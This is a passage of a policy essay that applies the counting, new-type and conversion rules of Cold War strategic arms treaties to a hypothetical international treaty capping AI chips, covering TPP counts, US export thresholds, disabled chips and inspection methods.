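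New START abandoned attribution for missiles and counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each one. The two sides exchanged lists of the loads on individual missiles, and inspectors checked a sample. Because flight tests no longer set the count for a type, New START required each side to share data from at most five tests a year, whereas START I had required open sharing with limited exceptions, as the Arms Control Association explains. But New START did not track warheads once they were removed. A missile built for three warheads but carrying one counted as one, and its owner could keep the other two in storage.

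### A peak-speed rule for chips

A chip rule based on START I could count every unit of a chip model at the highest TPP that its maker has published or that anyone has measured on any unit of that model, regardless of the unit's power setting, software limits or use. This example is not taken from any published proposal. Under it, ten thousand H100s would count as 10,000 H100-equivalents whether they were training a new AI model, ranking adverts or running at half power to save electricity. Inspectors would need to identify the chip model and count the units, without examining the owner's work.

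The alternative, modelled on New START, is to declare each chip's actual speed and check a sample, but this seems a poor fit. Adding a warhead to a missile takes a crew and special equipment at the silo, whereas an operator can raise a chip's power limit with a command after the inspectors leave. Carter's point about checking every missile also applies much more strongly when there are millions of chips.

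Finding a counterpart to the flight test is harder. A country has to fly a missile before it can rely on it, and its rivals can watch the flight with radar, whereas a chip maker tests its products in a laboratory where outsiders cannot watch. But a company that sells chips wants buyers to know how fast they are, and a rival government can buy one and measure its speed on large matrix multiplications in each number format. For chips on the open market, the published specification and an independent measurement together would serve the same purpose as a flight test. A company or government that builds chips only for itself has no such reason to publish specifications, so the treaty would have to let inspectors pick units at random from the factory or the data centre and test them.

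The case for the rule rests on three premises: the units of a model are equally capable, testing reveals the most the model can do, and the parties can tolerate some over-counting.

### Differences within a model

Factories mass-produce chips to the same design, and each unit has to meet its specification, so the first premise looks safer for chips than it was for silos. But one name, or one design, can cover several speeds. NVIDIA sells the H100 both as the SXM module and as a slower plug-in card with fewer processing blocks switched on. The chip in NVIDIA's GB200 servers is essentially a B200 with a higher power limit, and it is rated at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary B200.

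If the treaty put both versions of the B200 in one type, 10,000 ordinary B200s would count as about 25,000 H100-equivalents instead of 23,000. That seems acceptable, since their owner might be able to raise the power limit. Counting the plug-in H100 at the SXM rate is harder to defend if its disabled blocks can never be switched on. Whether the rule is reasonable therefore depends largely on how the treaty defines each type.

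Chips of equal speed can also differ in usefulness. A thousand H100s joined by a fast network can train one large model together, while a thousand H100s in separate offices mostly can't. TPP is the same in both cases. The type rule would count both sets as if they were networked, the more dangerous arrangement, which is the cautious choice when owners can move chips between buildings.

### What a test can miss

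Carter doubted the second premise even for missiles. He told Gromyko that a country could test a new missile and then install existing, proven MIRVs on it. Gromyko found this argument strange and asked since when the United States had been technically underdeveloped. But Carter's worry was reasonable, and START I's 40 percent rule partly addresses it, because the minimum depends on how much a missile can lift as well as how many re-entry vehicles it has released.

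Chip makers routinely sell chips with parts switched off. The H100's die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, has 144 processing blocks, of which 132 are active in the SXM version. This lets NVIDIA sell dies with a few flawed blocks. If all 144 ran at the same clock speed, the TPP would be about 17,300 instead of 15,824. The strict counterpart to START I's rule on empty dispensing manoeuvres would count all 144 blocks, since the circuits are physically there. Owners could fairly object that some of the blocks don't work.

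The gap is much larger for the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for China to stay within American export limits. It uses the H100's silicon design and has a TPP of 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. That figure is the fair count if the maker has permanently disabled the missing capacity, but the fair count is far higher if firmware merely limits the chip. Distinguishing the two cases requires physical inspection. A published rating alone is not enough, because a limit may later be removed. In 2021 NVIDIA sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and within weeks accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

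A minimum modelled on the 40 percent rule could help with such chips. As a construction, suppose a treaty charged every chip with at least 40 percent of the H100's TPP per square millimetre of die, or alternatively at least 40 percent of its TPP per gigabyte of memory. Both minimums would then work out as follows:

| Chip | Die area | Memory | Rated TPP | Minimum by die area | Minimum by memory |
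|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 826 mm² | 80 GB | 4,992 | 6,400 | 6,300 |
| H100 SXM | 814 mm² | 80 GB | 15,824 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| H200 | 814 mm² | 141 GB | 15,824 | 6,300 | 11,200 |
| H20 | 814 mm² | 96 GB | 2,368 | 6,300 | 7,600 |

Either minimum would raise the H20's count to around three times its rating, but both would also over-count the A100, which has no comparable hidden capability. The A100 is an older chip with larger transistors, so a die of almost the same size performs less than a third as much computation. START I's formula had less of this problem because it used the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the missile in question, so it adjusted as warheads became lighter. A die-area minimum would need a similar term, perhaps the highest TPP per square millimetre achieved by any chip made with the same process.

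Die area would at least be familiar, because the Commerce Department's October 2023 export rules already set thresholds for "performance density", which is TPP divided by die area. TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20 has more memory than the H100, so TPP understates how fast the H20 can run a large model. A minimum based on memory would correct some of this.

Later gains from software only partly undermine a rule based on peak speed. If engineers raise a chip's use from 30 to 45 percent of its peak speed, the chip does 50 percent more work, but the rule has counted it at 100 percent from the beginning. The rule fails when software changes what a given amount of arithmetic can achieve. A developer that learns to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, as DeepSeek did for much of the arithmetic behind its V3 model, can perform about twice as many operations per second on the same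 chip. The chip's TPP stays the same, so no hardware test could reveal the gain, and a treaty could respond only by lowering its ceiling.

A later test might show that a chip model's rated peak was too low. If the true figure for the H100 turned out to be 10 percent higher, the count for a country with a million of them would rise by 100,000 H100-equivalents without the country buying anything, which could put it in breach. SALT II avoided a similar problem by freezing the number of re-entry vehicles on existing ICBM types. A chip treaty could forbid chipmakers from releasing firmware that raises a model's peak speed, and give owners time to retire chips if a measurement proves the old figure wrong.

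### Who bears the over-count

The Soviet Union could accept the over-count at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk because its leaders knew what they were giving up when they agreed to it and got something in return. The silos also belonged to the state, whereas private companies would bear much of the burden of a national cap on chips. A firm that ran its chips slowly would use up as much of the allowance per chip as one that ran them at full speed.

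Counting every chip at its maximum capability would discourage restraint. Once a silo counted as a MIRV launcher, replacing its SS-11 with an SS-19 added nothing to the count. Similarly, a data centre already counted at peak speed would have no treaty reason to run below it. This matters less if the cap is meant to limit what a country could do in a crisis, because the parties will have assumed full speed when they set the number. But if the cap is meant to reduce the amount of AI training taking place, the rule works against that aim.

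Over-counting would also affect some countries more than others. A hundred thousand H20s would count as 15,000 H100-equivalents at their rated speed, 40,000 under the die-area minimum and 100,000 if the treaty treated them as H100s. NVIDIA designed the H20 for China, which would argue for the lowest figure. Negotiators might name the H20 in an annex with its own count, much as SALT II named the two missile fields.

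START I's reduced attribution suggests a more general remedy, which also relies on how the chips are built. A country could register some units of an existing model at a lower TPP if the maker had permanently disabled the corresponding circuits and no data centre held both full-speed and reduced units of that model. The treaty would cap the total reduction, as START I did at 1,250 warheads, about 21 percent of its final ceiling. The same share of a ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents would be roughly a million. The ban on mixing would probably be easy to obey, since operators tend to fill a hall with one kind of server, and inspectors would not have to sort chips that look identical.

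## What makes a missile or a chip a new type

A rule that counts every unit of a type alike needs a second rule that says how much a unit must change to become a new type. If the threshold is too high, a country can rebuild a missile piece by piece and still have it counted as the old type, while a threshold that is too low forces countries to negotiate over every minor improvement.

SALT I had no agreed boundary between "light" and "heavy" missiles, which allowed the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-19. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), Washington had announced that it would treat anything over 70 cubic metres as heavy. The SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres, replaced the SS-11, at 69, but the State Department conceded that this broke no provision. The 10 to 15 percent limit on silo growth was also ambiguous. Increasing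 a silo's depth by 15 percent adds 15 percent to its volume, but increasing its diameter by 15 percent as well brings the gain to 52 percent. SALT II replaced this limit with a 32 percent cap on volume growth, which is the gain from widening a silo by 15 percent without deepening it.

### Five percent in SALT II

SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. Its agreed statements, printed with the articles in the State Department's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), define a new type by comparison with the missiles that either side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages, if any stage burned solid fuel instead of liquid or the reverse, or if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. A missile could fly with fewer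 re-entry vehicles or decoys, and correspondingly less fuel, without counting as new, even if that made it more than 5 percent lighter.

Designers could change the size and weight of the one permitted new type until its 25th launch, or its last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Over the last twelve of those launches, the values could not differ from one another by more than 10 percent. After that, the size and weight had to stay within 5 percent of the values they had reached.

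### The SS-25

According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types. The Soviets refused, and the two sides compromised on one new type each. The United States planned to use its allowance for the MX missile. In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 and declared it as its permitted new type. Early in 1983 it began testing a second missile, the truck-mounted SS-25, which it described as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

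The American case rested mainly on throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a now-declassified directive, added a fallback argument. SALT II barred tests of an existing single-warhead missile whose re-entry vehicle weighed less than half its throw-weight, because such a missile would have room for more warheads. By the American figures, the SS-25's re-entry vehicle was below that limit, so the missile violated the treaty even if it was not a new type.

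The Soviet news agency Tass called the charges mythical and said that no second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of staff, said in 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25. He could have been right. If the American figure for the SS-13 was 16 percent too low and the figure for the SS-25 was 20 percent too high, the true difference was exactly 5 percent. The Soviet Union refused to publish the specifications and encrypted more of the radio data from the SS-25's test flights than it had for any other missile, so American analysts had to estimate from a distance whether the difference was within the 5 percent tolerance.

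The Americans were probably right about the SS-25. In the data that Moscow later declared for START I, the SS-13 has a throw-weight of 600 kg and the SS-25 has 1,000 kg, although START I measured throw-weight under rules that SALT II lacked. Reagan had already listed the SS-25 first among the Soviet violations of SALT II in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, and he gave Soviet noncompliance as the main reason for ending American observance of the unratified treaty in May 1986.

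### Higher thresholds in START I

START I permitted new types of missile, except heavy ones, and gave each its own warhead count. Under SALT II a country wanted its new missile to pass as an old one, but under START I it might want to pass off an old missile as new, test it with fewer warheads and get a lower count. The thresholds for a new type in the State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* are therefore higher than those in SALT II.

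| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Different number | Different number |
| Propellant of any stage | Different | Different |
| Launch weight | Differs by more than 5% | Differs by 10% or more |
| Length | Differs by more than 5% | Missile without front section, or first stage alone, differs by 10% or more |
| Diameter | Largest diameter differs by more than 5% | First stage differs by 5% or more |
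| Throw-weight | Differs by more than 5% | Rises by 21% or more, and first-stage length changes by 5% or more |

A hypothetical missile has a launch weight of 45 tonnes, a first stage 8 metres long and a throw-weight of 1,000 kg. Its successor has a launch weight of 48 tonnes, a first stage 8.5 metres long and a throw-weight of 1,180 kg. Under SALT II, either its launch weight or its throw-weight alone would have made the successor a new type. Under START I, it would have been the same type, because none of the changes reaches its threshold. With a throw-weight of 1,210 kg, it would have been a new type under START I as well.

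The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* says that a country should have to make a "significant effort", including engineering development and flight tests, before a missile counts as a new type. A new type also had to differ from every type already declared, though it could differ from one in its fuel and from another in its diameter. Moving a land-based missile into a submarine did not make it a new type.

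START I also dealt with the causes of the SS-25 dispute. A change in throw-weight made a missile a new type only if its length, which is much easier to observe, had also changed. The two governments exchanged technical data on their missiles and banned the encryption of flight-test data, with limited exceptions. If a country claimed that a missile was a new type because of its launch weight, the other side could weigh the old missile and the new one.

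START I recognised variants within a type. A missile was a variant if one of its dimensions differed by more than 3 percent from others of its type without reaching the threshold for a new type, and its owner could voluntarily declare smaller differences. Heavy bombers also had categories, based on their weapons or purpose. The B-52 was a type, "equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles" was a category, and the B-52G and B-52H were variants within that category. A bomber's category determined how many warheads it counted as, so a B-52G equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead instead of the usual ten.

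### Chips built to fit the rule

US export rules have separated advanced AI chips from other chips since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling them to China. The first rule covered chips whose speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's A100 barely met both thresholds, at 4,992 and 600.

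Within weeks NVIDIA offered the A800, the same chip with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Both did the arithmetic used for AI as fast as the originals. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so good engineers could work around the slower links.

The wording of the 2022 chip rule made it easy to design a chip that avoided the rule, because the designer had to bring only one of two features below its threshold. Under SALT II, a single difference was enough to make a missile new, so a designer who wanted to keep the old status had to hold every dimension within 5 percent.

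In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test on links. Its new rule uses TPP and performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of logic die. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test stops a buyer from assembling the same computing power out of small chips. A 270-square-millimetre die with a TPP of 1,600 would meet the density threshold, and three of them would have a combined TPP of 4,800. A second class covers chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

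| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | TPP per mm² | Over the 2022 thresholds | Over the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

NVIDIA responded with the H20, which has a TPP 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and a density below 3.2. It has the full-speed links that the A800 and H800 lacked, and its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal when a chip is running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

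A January 2026 rule added memory bandwidth to the thresholds. The Commerce Department now considers licences for China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The H200 (TPP 15,824, 4,800 GB/s) meets both limits, while the B200 (TPP 36,000, 8,000 GB/s) exceeds both. The rule also caps a product's sales to China at half its sales to American customers, so the definition of a product matters again. A model designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

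Export controls show how quickly a chip designer can respond to a threshold. The Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that the A800 used, and another eighteen months to restrict the H20. The controls are an imperfect test of a treaty, because NVIDIA could sell anything below the threshold and the department could change the threshold without China's consent.

### Which part of a chip defines its type

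The following scheme is modeled on START I and does not come from any published proposal. A chip's type could be defined by the design of its logic die and the number of those dies in the package. Differences in memory, active processing blocks and links would define variants within a type.

Defining a chip's type by its logic die would fit START I's standard of significant effort, because a new die takes years to design and needs a set of manufacturing masks that costs tens of millions of dollars. Inspectors can open a sample package and compare the die with a reference. The H100, H800, H200 and H20 share a die design, so they would all count as one type, and the H800's slower links would not have given it a new legal status.

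Memory is a weaker basis for defining a chip type. A packaging plant can fit different memory stacks around the same die, as NVIDIA did with the H200, so a maker could create a new type with little effort. But the stacks matter too much to ignore, and an X-ray can show how many there are. The United States has controlled exports of the fastest stacks as separate goods since December 2024. Links between chips are an even weaker basis, because a maker may restrict them with a fuse or a software setting that an inspector can't see from outside.

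START I's percentage thresholds would not work for chips. Between the A100 and the H100, TPP more than tripled while the die shrank by 1.5 percent, so a rule that required a 5 percent change in size would have counted both as the same type. The gain came partly from a finer manufacturing process, which raised the number of transistors from 54 billion to 80 billion. A chip treaty could count any change in manufacturing process as creating a new type, as START I did for any change in propellant.

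### Packages, racks and wafers

The B200 has two logic dies that software treats as one processor. NVIDIA itself has changed how it counts them. In 2025 it announced that its next rack, with 72 packages, would be called NVL144 after the number of dies, but in January 2026 it went back to NVL72.

For missiles stored in stages, START I (the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) counted the first stage as the missile, so a country could not lower its total by taking missiles apart. The logic die could serve the same purpose for chips. Each die would carry its share of the package's TPP, so a B200 would count as 36,000 whether a treaty treated it as one chip or two.

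The difference matters wherever a rule sets a threshold per chip. The American formula adds up all the processors in a package. A package with half a B200 (one die and half the memory) would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, both under the January 2026 ceilings. Two of these packages would match the full B200's TPP. They would not work together quite as well, since the link between the dies inside a B200 is more than five times as fast as the link between packages, but they would be close enough for most work. At the other extreme, a count of chips would record Cerebras's processor as one chip, although it takes up most of a silicon wafer and has 57 times the area of an H100.

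A rack raises the opposite problem, because it is sold as a single machine. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 packages, or about 180 H100-equivalents. That is eleven times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, and two of the rack's 18 computing trays would exceed their limit. American export rules cover a server because it contains a listed chip and set no separate threshold for the whole server. A treaty could likewise count the dies in the rack and register the rack as the place where they are installed. If the treaty instead gave each rack model its own count, a maker could change the number of trays and reopen the question of how to count the rack.

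### A new chip every year

START I listed six existing types of American long-range missile in 1991, which had entered service over about 25 years. NVIDIA alone introduced the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300 between 2020 and 2025, along with several reduced versions, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have their own series. A die-based rule would treat the H200 as only a variant of the H100, but the classifying body would still have to assess several new types a year.

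A commission that needs both governments to agree would fall behind. It could instead apply a default count. The maker would notify the commission of a new die before shipping any, and the chip would count at its published peak performance from the first shipment. A government that doubted the figure could ask for a test, and the highest credible figure would apply until the test was done, so the maker would never gain from delay. START I set a short deadline for smaller matters, requiring a country that notified a new variant to exhibit it to the other side within 15 to 30 days.

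### Counting performance without types

The alternative is to drop the boundaries between classes and add up TPP across all chips. Designers would then have no threshold to stay under, because each chip would count in proportion to its TPP. Half a B200 would count half as much as a whole one, and the H20, which stayed out of the second class by 32 points, would count only 32 points less than a chip at the threshold.

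The weakness of counting chips by TPP is that it ignores memory bandwidth. One H100 counts as much as 6.7 H20s, so a country near its ceiling could swap each H100 for that many H20s and get eight times the memory bandwidth without raising its count. That would be an excellent trade for running models. The obvious fix, again hypothetical, is to count each chip by its TPP or its memory bandwidth relative to an H100, whichever is higher. The H20 would then count as 1.2 instead of 0.15. But the A100 would also rise from 0.32 to 0.6 and the H200 from 1 to 1.4, giving every owner of those chips a reason to object to the formula.

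TPP also depends on which number formats chip designers favor. The chip in NVIDIA's GB300 servers is 50 percent faster than its predecessor on 4-bit numbers but no faster on 8-bit ones. Because the highest result applies, its TPP rises from 40,000 to 60,000, and a laboratory that trains with 8-bit numbers would use 50 percent more of its allowance per chip without training any faster.

Even a continuous measure would still need types. Inspectors in a data centre can't time every chip, so they would read the model number and look up its TPP in a register, and someone would have to decide which chips share an entry. Listing a chip under the wrong entry would matter less than under a type limit, because it would change the count only by the difference in TPP between two chips and would not decide whether the chip was legal. The parties would also need to agree on how to measure peak speed before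 the first dispute. Throw-weight was also a continuous quantity, and the argument over the SS-25 could go on for years because the parties had not agreed on how to measure it.

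## How converted weapons and disabled chips are told apart from active ones

Type rules also count units that their owner has rebuilt for another purpose. An air force that turns a bomber into a tanker will want it removed from the bomber count, and the other side will want to know that it can't soon carry bombs again. The strategic arms treaties set tests for such claims, and each treaty's test was easier to pass than the last. Owners of AI chips would make similar claims about chips they had slowed down or switched off, but an observer can tell much less from a chip than from an aircraft.

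### Aircraft that could not do the mission

SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. Under the agreed statements in the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the USSR* (1979), the difference had to be in a feature that affected whether the aircraft could perform that mission, and the other side had to be able to verify it by national technical means. A coat of white paint would not have qualified because it has no effect on the mission, nor would disconnecting the bomb release inside the fuselage, which the other side could not have verified. Removing the bomb bay doors and closing the fuselage over the gap would probably have met both requirements.

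The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers. SALT II required it to give them differences of this kind within six months of entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. The two governments were more lenient with the Tu-142, a submarine hunter derived from the Tu-95 bomber. They declared it a different type in its current configuration and added that this set no precedent. Presumably no exterior feature could have proved that it was unable to carry bombs.

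SALT II relaxed the test for bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Among bomber types already in service, any externally observable difference was enough to separate the aircraft equipped for cruise missiles from the rest. A B-52 without the missiles still has the size and range to carry them, so the United States could hardly have shown that it was incapable of doing so. The US Air Force later gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs rounded fairings where the wings meet the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. Without a rule like this, every B-52 might have counted as a cruise-missile carrier. The United States declared 573 heavy bombers in 1979, nearly all of them B-52s. If all of them had counted, they and the country's 1,046 MIRV launchers would have totaled 1,619, above the combined ceiling of 1,320.

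### From satellites to inspectors

Under START I, an aircraft still counted at the higher figure until its owner showed otherwise. According to the U.S. State Department's text, once any bomber of a type carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as carrying them, except those that were not equipped for them and were distinguishable from those that were. Within a type, bombers with other nuclear weapons, bombers with only conventional weapons, training aircraft and "former heavy bombers" also had to be distinguishable from one another. Former heavy bombers were reconnaissance, tanker and jamming aircraft that carried neither nuclear weapons nor conventional weapons for attacking the ground. Depending on its group, a B-52 could count as ten warheads, one or none.

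The timing rules also put the owner at a disadvantage. A bomber newly equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles entered that category as soon as it left the workshop, but one converted to a less heavily armed category kept its old status until the other side had inspected it or let a 20-day period pass without doing so.

START I defined "distinguishable" by the totality of functional and external differences that satellites could observe. Differences visible during an inspection counted only if the inspecting side thought the satellite evidence inconclusive. New START dropped that condition. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the differences could be visible either from space or during an inspection. A modified bracket inside a weapons bay could therefore be enough.

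New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, barred nuclear and conventional heavy bombers from sharing an air base unless both sides agreed. Each side had to exhibit the first converted item of each type, and the other side could later send inspectors to confirm conversions.

The definitions in START I and New START cover only how to tell two aircraft apart. SALT II's phrase also covered whether the aircraft could still do its old job, which the two later treaties left to separate conversion procedures. START I required the owner to modify the weapons bays and to remove or modify the attachment points for weapons under the wings. New START listed similar changes and also allowed the owner to devise another method.

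### The Trident tubes and the B-52Hs

The United States reached New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers partly by conversion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, or 56 in all. The Air Force set out to remove 30 operational B-52Hs from the count by converting them to carry only conventional weapons, but did not publicly describe the changes. For submarine tubes, New START's listed procedure was to remove the hatch, the fairing around it and, if present, the gas generator. The tube could stay in the hull, next to 20 that still held missiles. Under START I, the Navy would have had to cut out the whole missile section.

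On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia announced that it had met them and complained about the American conversions. Its foreign ministry said Russia could not verify that the conversions permanently ruled out the use of Trident missiles on the submarines and nuclear weapons on the bombers.

The complaint could affect compliance with only one of the treaty's three limits, the cap of 800 launchers and bombers. In September 2017 the United States declared exactly 800. If the 56 tubes and 30 bombers still counted, the true total was 886, almost 11 percent over the limit. The United States also declared 660 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,393 warheads. Adding the 30 bombers to each figure would have left both under their limits of 700 and 1,550.

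The United States replied that the procedures were sufficient. New START's protocol also favoured the United States, because a country had to demonstrate its method if the other side questioned it, but the other side had no right to reject the method or demand changes. If Russia was still unconvinced after looking at a converted tube, it could only raise the matter again in the treaty's joint commission.

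The American position is hard to fault on procedure, because Russia had accepted a treaty that left the choice of method largely to the owner, and it could use the same freedom for its own silos and bombers. But Russia's objection had merit on substance. New START required converted tubes to be "incapable of launching SLBMs", and a demonstration that parts are missing doesn't establish how long a shipyard would need to put them back.

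In March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington said his government would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States dealt with the complaint. Moscow did not hold to that condition. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* records that the two sides agreed on 3 February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. By then inspections had stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. The public record contains no settlement of the complaint before the treaty expired in February 2026.

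New START had a better arrangement for four other Trident submarines, which the Navy had converted to carry cruise missiles. These submarines had still counted under START I. Under New START, Russia could inspect them six times over the life of the treaty, but no more than twice each, to confirm that the Navy had not converted the tubes back. Repeat inspections can show whether a conversion has been reversed, and they are practical for only four submarines.

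### Ways to disable a chip

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight published proposals for restricting chips. Five include limits on the data links between chips, four include kill-switches, three include firmware that runs only under a licence, and two include caps on a chip's speed or on the number formats it can use. Most of these measures are meant for chips that stay in service under supervision, not for deciding whether a disabled chip should leave the count. The comparison below applies the bomber rules to chips by analogy, and its entries are engineering judgements that chip makers would need to test.

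| Method | Is the capability gone? | Is the change visible? | Is it costly to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or firmware limit | Only while the limit is in force | No | No |
| Permanently blown fuses | Yes, for the circuits they control | Not from outside the package | Probably, depending on the design |
| Memory removed | Yes, for almost all AI work | To an inspector with an X-ray machine | Yes, it takes a packaging plant |
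| Links to other chips removed | Only for work shared among many chips | To an inspector | No, it takes cables and boards |
| Physical destruction | Yes | To an inspector | Irreversible |

Inspectors can't confirm that a chip has been disabled, or even destroyed, without the owner's help, because satellites can't see into a server. When a country blows up a silo, its rival already knows from satellite images which silo it was. But an owner who shreds a chip has to let inspectors read the serial number beforehand and watch the shredding, because otherwise the fragments could come from an older or faulty chip.

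A software limit is the weakest basis for removing a chip from the count, because manufacturers and users have undone such limits before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheater is a well-resourced state and warns that the security features of existing chips may not withstand an attack by one.

Fuses are tiny connections on the die that can be burned out to disable a circuit permanently. They come closest to the irreversibility Russia wanted from the Trident conversions, since nobody can refit a blown fuse. Inspectors would still need design documents from the maker to confirm that the fuse controls the circuit it is supposed to disable.

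Removing the links is the closest parallel to turning a bomber into a tanker, because it takes away one mission and leaves another. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections among themselves and a very slow connection to anything outside. The group could answer users' questions efficiently but not join a large training run spread over many such groups without a large loss of efficiency. An inspector could see that the cables needed for such a run are missing. It would still be unwise to stop counting the chips, because 128 H100s running at half their rated speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six months without any outside connection, which is enough to reach the training threshold that Scher and colleagues want to prohibit.

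### Checking a chip that looks the same

Under START I, a country eliminated a bomber by cutting off its tail, separating the wings and cutting the remaining fuselage in two. Satellites could photograph the pieces while they lay in the open. By contrast, a server full of H100s with blown fuses looks the same as a server full of working ones, both to a satellite and to an inspector standing in front of it. Four remedies could help, but none solves the problem completely.

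**Seals.** Inspectors could test a batch of disabled chips, lock them in a cabinet and put a tamper-evident seal on the door. An intact seal on the next visit means nobody has opened the cabinet. Like the fairings on the B-52Gs, the seal makes a difference visible but doesn't cause it. Inspectors would discover a break-in only when they next checked the seal, which may be months later. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version, an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. It would house a secure processor that supervises the chip, and they thought in 2024 that one such design could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

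**Electrical tests on samples.** An inspector could run a standard calculation on randomly chosen chips and measure their speed. If a site holds a large number of disabled chips and the owner has secretly restored some of them, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips tested)^(number restored)

Suppose inspectors test 300 of 10,000 chips, or 3 percent. If the owner has restored 100 chips, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If the owner has restored 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, the chance falls to 39 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take about 1,700 tests, which is manageable for one site.

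The harder problem is that, as with the H20, a speed test can't show whether fuses or firmware are limiting a chip. If the limit is in firmware, the owner could remove it soon after the test, or could have restored it just before. Speed tests are therefore useful only together with evidence of how the maker disabled the chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose powering hardware off where other checks leave doubt, and verifying continuously that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Of the four remedies, this is the most reliable for showing what chips are doing now, since a chip without electricity can't compute. At large sites, satellites can help by showing that the cooling fans have stopped. But powering off is also the easiest remedy to reverse, so a powered-off chip would fail SALT II's test of being unable to perform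 the mission. A treaty may treat powered-off chips leniently, as it may missiles in storage, but it should still cover them.

**Separate sites.** New START's ban on shared air bases would carry over well to AI chips. If owners had to keep fully disabled chips in buildings with no working AI chips, any working chip that inspectors found there would be a violation. Electricity use would also help reveal working chips. Ten thousand active H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 14.5 MW, while a warehouse of disabled ones needs power for little more than lighting. Even 16 active H100s would add around 23 kW, which is far too little to detect by satellite but easy to see on the warehouse's meter. The arrangement doesn't work for chips that are only partly disabled and still earning money, because their power draw isn't close to zero.

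A sensible regime would combine all four methods. It would disable the chips with fuses or missing memory, test a sample to confirm that they are disabled, and keep them in sealed storage at a separate, metered site. Because the owner would have to pay to guard chips it could not use, it might well prefer to shred them.

### Whether only destruction should count

A simpler rule would count a chip until somebody destroys it. START I came close to this for silos, which a country had to excavate to a depth of at least eight metres or blow up to a depth of at least six. The rule left little to argue about, but it kept empty silos in the count. The United States had emptied 50 Peacekeeper silos by 2005 and 50 Minuteman III silos by 2008, and all 100 still counted under START I because nobody had demolished them. New START allowed cheaper methods, such as filling a silo with gravel, but that flexibility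 left room for the dispute over the Trident tubes.

The case for destruction is stronger for chips than it was for silos or bombers. Chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear, so an owner who needs room under a ceiling for new chips would often be glad to scrap old ones. A chip with no memory or no working circuits also has no other use, whereas a bomber can serve for decades in another role, as the B-52 has. For chips that are supposed to be completely out of use, a destruction-only rule would cost owners little once the chips are a few years old.

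A rule that removes chips from the count only when they are destroyed would cost much more at the start of a treaty than one that also accepts disabled chips. A government asked to cut its computing capacity by a third would have to shred new chips worth billions of dollars, even though its rival might leave the agreement within a year. It would be far more willing to disable them. A destruction-only rule also gives no credit for a chip that the maker has permanently slowed, so makers have no reason to build slower chips for permitted work.

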